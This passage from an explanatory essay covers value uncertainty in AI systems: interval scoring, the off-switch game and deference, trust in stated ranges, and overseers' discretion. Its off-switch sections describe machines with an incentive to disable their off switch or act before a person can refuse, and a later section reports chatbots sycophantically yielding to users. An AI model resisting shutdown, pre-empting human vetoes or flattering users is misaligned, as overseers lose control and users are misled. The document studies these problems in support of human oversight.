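The score can even penalize an honest range for a probability. Suppose a system reports that the chance of the next annotator picking A is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the developer scores this interval against the annotator's pick. The pick is recorded as either 0 or 1, so it always falls outside the interval. If the true chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 4.0, compared with 1.0 for an interval from 0 to 1. It makes more sense to score the interval against the share of a thousand annotators who pick A. If that share were 0.65, the penalty would be only 0.2. A system can then report sampling uncertainty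 honestly, but only if it has a single distribution over the possible shares.

### What outcome could test a claim about values?

All these scores need an outcome. We can test a forecast that 60% of people prefer A against the next annotator's judgement, and test it well against a thousand judgements. But suppose a system reports that the difference in value between A and B runs from −1 to 1 because the question has no settled answer. No later event will reveal a true difference, which doesn't exist if the report is right.

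Scoring a system against annotators' picks can't reward it for reporting its intervals honestly, because a system that attributes a 50–50 split to firm disagreement gets the same Brier score as one that attributes it to people's inability to rank the answers.

Drawing rules at random has a further problem when the reports are about values, because the forecaster's reward depends on how much the decision-maker benefits. In the earlier example, answer A was worth 8 on one value function and 2 on the other. If the system recommends A, its reward depends on how much weight each function deserves, which is what the system was supposed to report. The developer would need to have settled that question already to know how large the reward should be.

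Some claims about indeterminacy do have observable consequences. A system could forecast whether an annotator will give a different answer next week, or whether a small improvement to option A will lead them to prefer it to option B. Developers could score either forecast with an ordinary Brier score.

Response sets, in which annotators mark every option they consider reasonable, can make both ends of an interval observable. For population 2 in the earlier toxicity example, the share for "yes" runs from 20% to 70%. The lower end is the chance that the next annotator marks only "yes", and the upper end is the chance that they include "yes" at all. A developer can apply the Brier score to each forecast and add the two penalties. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.37, compared with 0.50 for a system that reports 40% for both ends, the share of forced choices that are "yes".

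This is consistent with the impossibility results, because they concern an interval for the chance of one event, and the endpoints here are the chances of two different events. If the system has seen only a few response sets, it may have only a range for each endpoint, and the impossibility results apply to those ranges.

A good score would still show only that the system predicts what people mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a person's attitudes from their ability to report them. It traces a similar distinction to Levi, between an indeterminate state of mind and one that a person has trouble observing in themselves. An annotator may mark both answers because their values are unsettled, because they have a preference they haven't noticed, or because they want to finish sooner. The system would earn the same score for predicting the marks in each case, and the developer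 has no outcome to score the annotator against.

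## What does human oversight gain and lose?

A system's uncertainty about someone's values can be useful even if no later event could confirm it, because it gives the system a reason to ask before acting. Intervals can improve oversight only if systems defer when they are unsure, leaving the decision to a human instead of acting on their own estimates, and if people use the ranges they see well.

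### Why an uncertain machine asks

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine whose only goal is to maximise a person's utility, but which is unsure what that utility is. The machine can act, do nothing (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

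The extra 8 points come from Alice's veto, which has a 40% chance of preventing an average loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person approves every good proposal and rejects every bad one, asking is never worse than the machine's best alternative, and is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. A machine with only the average, 10, could not calculate this gain.

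With such a reliable person, Rob doesn't need probabilities, because asking is at least as good as booking at once or doing nothing, whatever the booking is worth. But real people make mistakes, and a machine can mishear a yes as a no. The last column of the table shows how often Rob could act on a wrong answer before booking at once became the better choice.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask Alice, if she never errs | Asking is better if errors are rarer than |
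|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | never better |

Interruptions have a similar effect. If answering takes up one point's worth of Alice's time, asking is still worth 17 in the first row. In the second row, its value drops to 39.5, so Rob should book the room.

A machine shouldn't always defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against exaggerating a machine's uncertainty to make it more obedient. In their model, a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and too much uncertainty does more harm when the machine has many actions to choose from.

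### When the reason to ask runs out

The last row of the table shows the main objection to relying on uncertainty. As Rob learns about Alice, the range narrows to one number and the gain from asking falls to zero. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a machine has another source of information about Alice's values, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from that source instead of waiting for her answers, and then decide for itself.

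A machine that has correctly learned what Alice wants no longer needs to ask her, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in describing the possible reward functions can remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) If the programmers wrongly assume that every hotel is worth at least 5 to Alice, Rob has to interpret any refusal as a mistake and gains nothing by asking.

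If Alice has no settled view, watching her for longer won't reduce the range to a single value. But Rob will keep asking her only if Rob also keeps her conflicting values separate instead of averaging them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when a machine can't learn any more about its reward, replacing its distribution over rewards with the average doesn't change its behaviour. A machine that averaged over Alice's values would therefore act on a single number again.

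Sets of probabilities can also weaken the incentive to ask, and Neth warns that machines that use them don't always value information. Suppose Rob has only the interval from −40 to 60, with no probabilities, and acts on a wrong answer 5% of the time. Booking is then worth between −40 and 60, and asking is worth between −2 and 57. A worst-case rule would have Rob do nothing, because zero is better than −2, while maximality would permit booking, asking or doing nothing. With a uniform distribution over the same interval, asking is worth 16.7, compared with 10 for booking and zero for doing nothing.

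The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), this can give the machine a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. For example, Rob might know that Alice's usual hotel has closed, and book the expensive one before Alice, who doesn't know this, can refuse it.

### Learning from choices, then deciding whether to ask

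In their paper on uncertainty and incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues include the learning step in the game. They use a signalling game, in which one player with private information sends a message and the other acts on it. The person knows her own utilities, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options. The machine estimates her utilities from the list and suggests an alternative to her current plan. It can then carry out the suggestion, leave her plan alone, or defer and let her choose between the two.

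Suppose the machine estimates that its suggestion is worth 3 and her plan is worth 2. She judges each option with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, so if those values are right, she will pick the suggestion 76% of the time. If the machine treats its estimates as exact, deferring to her is worth 0.76 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 2.76, which is less than the 3 it expects from acting on its suggestion. If it instead assumes each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, deferring is worth 3.58, because she can correct some of the machine's mistakes even though she still makes her own.

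Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern, which the same group had first published in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025):

| | Machine treats its estimates as exact | Machine represents its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | deferring is never best | depends on how large the errors and the uncertainty are |

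If messages cost anything, the tie disappears too, and a machine that treats its estimates as exact never defers to anyone.

They checked this in 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the machine learn from those preferences in four ways. One method produced only a point estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the machine that used it never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy, and all led to similar decisions.

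The proof guaranteed the point-estimate result. The finding that rough approximations of uncertainty worked nearly as well as the most accurate method is more informative, because exact calculations are too slow for large systems. However, the simulations used small artificial problems rather than language models.

Developers can also keep people in charge with a fixed rule, which the proof doesn't rule out. They could program a system to send every refund above $500 to an employee, even if its reward model outputs single numbers. The proof applies to machines that defer only when they calculate that deferring serves the person better, and a fixed rule doesn't depend on that calculation. However, someone has to anticipate which cases need review.

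### How forced choice makes a rational person look erratic

So far, the person has had one utility function and has sometimes misjudged it. Benavoli and colleagues then consider someone who has two functions and makes no mistakes. If a task forces her to rank options she can't compare, she combines the functions using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's advantage over the second on each function, and let τ be the standard deviation of the weight. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the weight varies only slightly, the chance that she picks the first option is approximately

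Φ(average advantage / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ is again the normal curve's cumulative probability. The table applies this to the earlier choice between law (L), better-paid law (L+) and music (M), with an average weight of 0.5 and a τ of 0.1.

| Choice | d₁ | d₂ | Average advantage | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L+ or L | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| L+ or M | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 84% |
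| L or M | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

She is completely consistent when her two functions agree and wavers when they conflict. The first two choices have the same average advantage, so a machine that assumes a single utility function can only attribute the difference between them to error. If it also treats its estimates as exact, the earlier result applies and it never defers to her. It would then decide even the cases her values leave open, because its training data made her seem unreliable.

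Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting her say that she can't compare two options. The machine then learns several utility functions, and counts one action as better than another only if it dominates, which roughly means it does better on every function. They prove that when the person is rational, no alternative dominates deferring, whether or not the machine is uncertain. If she makes mistakes and the machine treats its estimates as exact, some alternative always dominates deferring. They also expect, but did not test, that a machine will defer more often when it has several functions to learn, because these are harder to estimate than one.

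The new guarantee is weaker than the old one, because an action that nothing dominates need not be the best. Suppose her current plan is music and the machine suggests law. The model assumes that she keeps her plan unless the suggestion is clearly better, so deferring leads to music, worth 5 on the first function and 6 on the second. Acting leads to law, worth 6 on the first and 5 on the second. Neither dominates, so dominance alone doesn't stop the machine from acting. Benavoli and colleagues say the machine takes no action in such cases, but developers would have to add that as a separate rule.

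They also partly answer Neth's worry about sets of probabilities. A machine can use precise probabilities to learn a person's several utility functions, as in the laptop example, and still record that those functions conflict. This seems a better design for oversight than giving up probabilities altogether.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people, who each read a short text containing a statistic. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

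| | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, but the caveat reduced both. Across four pooled experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The researchers also tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers, and found that adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but no less trustworthy.

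*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points. Individual reactions vary, though. Older research described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of people, and dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

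A bigger worry for oversight is that people pay little attention to a range's width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated it no more uncertain than people who saw the forecast alone. A system could therefore report an honest width and have little effect on the reader's judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may have lacked the context to tell whether a range was wide. An interface could provide that context, for example by showing how an interval compares with those for similar questions.

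All these statistics had a true value that better data could have estimated more precisely. The experiments don't show how people would read a range that exists because a question about values has no settled answer. Many would probably mistake it for an ordinary error bar unless the report explained the difference.

### Do people make better decisions when an AI states its uncertainty?

People can trust a system and still use it badly. Researchers therefore measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Recent studies show that stating uncertainty often changes how much advice people accept without making them better at spotting errors.

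*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before the era of language models in which percentages helped people perform better and trust an AI to the right degree. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. It also describes a study in which showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. That is a problem for any plan to send a system's hardest cases to human reviewers.

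Separating an AI's advice into parts seems to help a little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared overall advice with advice that also showed what each type of input data implied. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with overall advice alone and 66.9% when people saw both the separate parts and explanations. But the gain came from people following the advice more often, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those.

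Showing people an AI's uncertainty can also lead them to check its answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain a language model was about particular relations in its answer clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and said they relied more on the AI. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants who received explanations of house-price predictions in the form of intervals let the AI make the estimate more often than those who received no explanation, but this difference disappeared when some information about the house was missing.

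Other studies found weaker effects. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's stated confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

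Advice can also hide the reviewer's own uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice lowered the rate at which people suspended judgement by about 16 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by about 18 points. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect. The study's questions had correct answers, but if people react the same way to questions about values, a reviewer who can't rank two answers may stop saying so once the system recommends one. It would be safer to record the reviewer's view before showing them the system's interval.

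A range also leaves the reader with a choice to make. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so the result depends on the person's own strategy. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it and, at the other extreme, someone who picks from the set at random. With five options and a 95% chance that one of them is right, the expert would succeed 95% of the time and the guesser only 19%. For the expert, a wider set only takes longer to read. When a question about values has no right answer, even an expert can't recognise one, and the choice reflects the reviewer's own priorities.

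### Showing disagreement to users

Most users see only a chatbot's answer, not the reward model's output, and that answer may reveal nothing about how much people disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that chatbots should make disagreement visible within a conversation instead of agreeing with each user in turn.

Suppose half of users support a policy and half oppose it, and a chatbot tells each of them that they are right. Its answers together match public opinion exactly, so it would pass a test of whether its outputs reflect the distribution of views. But it never tells any user that half of people disagree with them.

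Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots to do three things. "Scoping" means presenting a contested view as one among several. "Signalling" means pointing out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones. "Repair" means changing position in response to evidence or argument, but not because the user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift towards the user's view, and they scored poorly on basing their revisions on reasons. These results may not apply to newer models. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as a principled revision.

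If users give higher ratings to a chatbot that backs down, a reward model will learn to reward backing down, and its interval may be narrow. Better intervals alone would therefore not solve this problem. Developers would also need to collect some judgements from people outside the conversation, or ask raters directly whether an answer represented the opposing view fairly.

How a chatbot describes disagreement probably affects trust too. "People disagree about this" resembles the verbal caveats that reduced trust in the experiments on statistics. A chatbot could instead say that 52% of 1,000 people surveyed preferred one option, and explain what the two sides care about. The percentage would help users tell a close split from a lone dissenter. This approach might also preserve trust on moral questions, but that is still a guess.

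### What review costs

The main practical benefit of reporting ambiguity is that people can concentrate on the cases that need them. If a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 333 hours. Reviewing only the pairs on which annotators would diverge would still take 130 hours if the rate were 39%, as in MultiPref. Reviewers would spend much of that time on differences over length and format.

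A stricter filter saves more time but misses more contested pairs. The best detector in *Diverging Preferences* ranked a contested pair above an uncontested one about 65% of the time on HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs were contested. If the scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow normal curves of equal width, the 1,000 most suspicious pairs out of 10,000 would include about 300 contested ones, twice as many as a random sample. Reviewing those 1,000 would take 33 hours and leave about 1,200 contested pairs unreviewed. Such a filter is good for finding examples to learn from, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to catch every serious conflict.

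Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which a machine suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept. If the machine has full information about her utilities and she never errs, she will accept any slight improvement on her current plan. The machine could therefore offer small improvements one at a time, which takes more of her time but benefits a company that charges for each use.

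Intervals also let systems and developers avoid committing themselves. A chatbot that calls every moral question contested will rarely say anything that can be proved wrong, and a very wide interval protects its developer in the same way. Rewards can't fully prevent this, because no ordinary scoring rule makes an honest interval score better than every other report. Auditors can catch the worst cases by including questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbour. If a system reports that this is unsettled, its intervals are too wide to guide anyone.

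### Who picks within the range?

When an interval leaves a decision open, whoever makes the decision gains power. In the Pell Grant example, the system should mention the grant if a low-income student's point counts more than 4/9 as much as a high-income student's. If the system reports an interval from 1/4 to 4 for this weight, an overseer who wants to leave the grant out can choose 0.3, and one who wants to mention it can choose 1. Both can truthfully say they stayed within the system's range.

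With a point estimate, someone has already used this discretion, often without noticing, by choosing the annotators, the candidate answers and the loss function. An interval leaves the choice until later and makes it easier to see. An overseer who picks a weight of 0.3 has to defend the claim that a poor student's gain counts for less than a third as much as a richer student's, whereas a developer who trains a standard reward model on the same comparisons never has to state a weight.

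The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the choice of weight. In the smaller DICES dataset, the crowd was more lenient about safety than the experts. A company that sends contested cases to safety specialists will therefore get a more cautious chatbot than one that sends them to a panel of users, even if both start from the same intervals.

An audit is possible only if the company records each overseer's weight and reasons. Overseers could state these before they learn which answer the weight favours, and then use the same weight in similar cases unless they explain a change. Without such a record, an overseer could choose 0.3 when that gives the result they want and 3 the next time, and nobody checking a single decision would see anything wrong.
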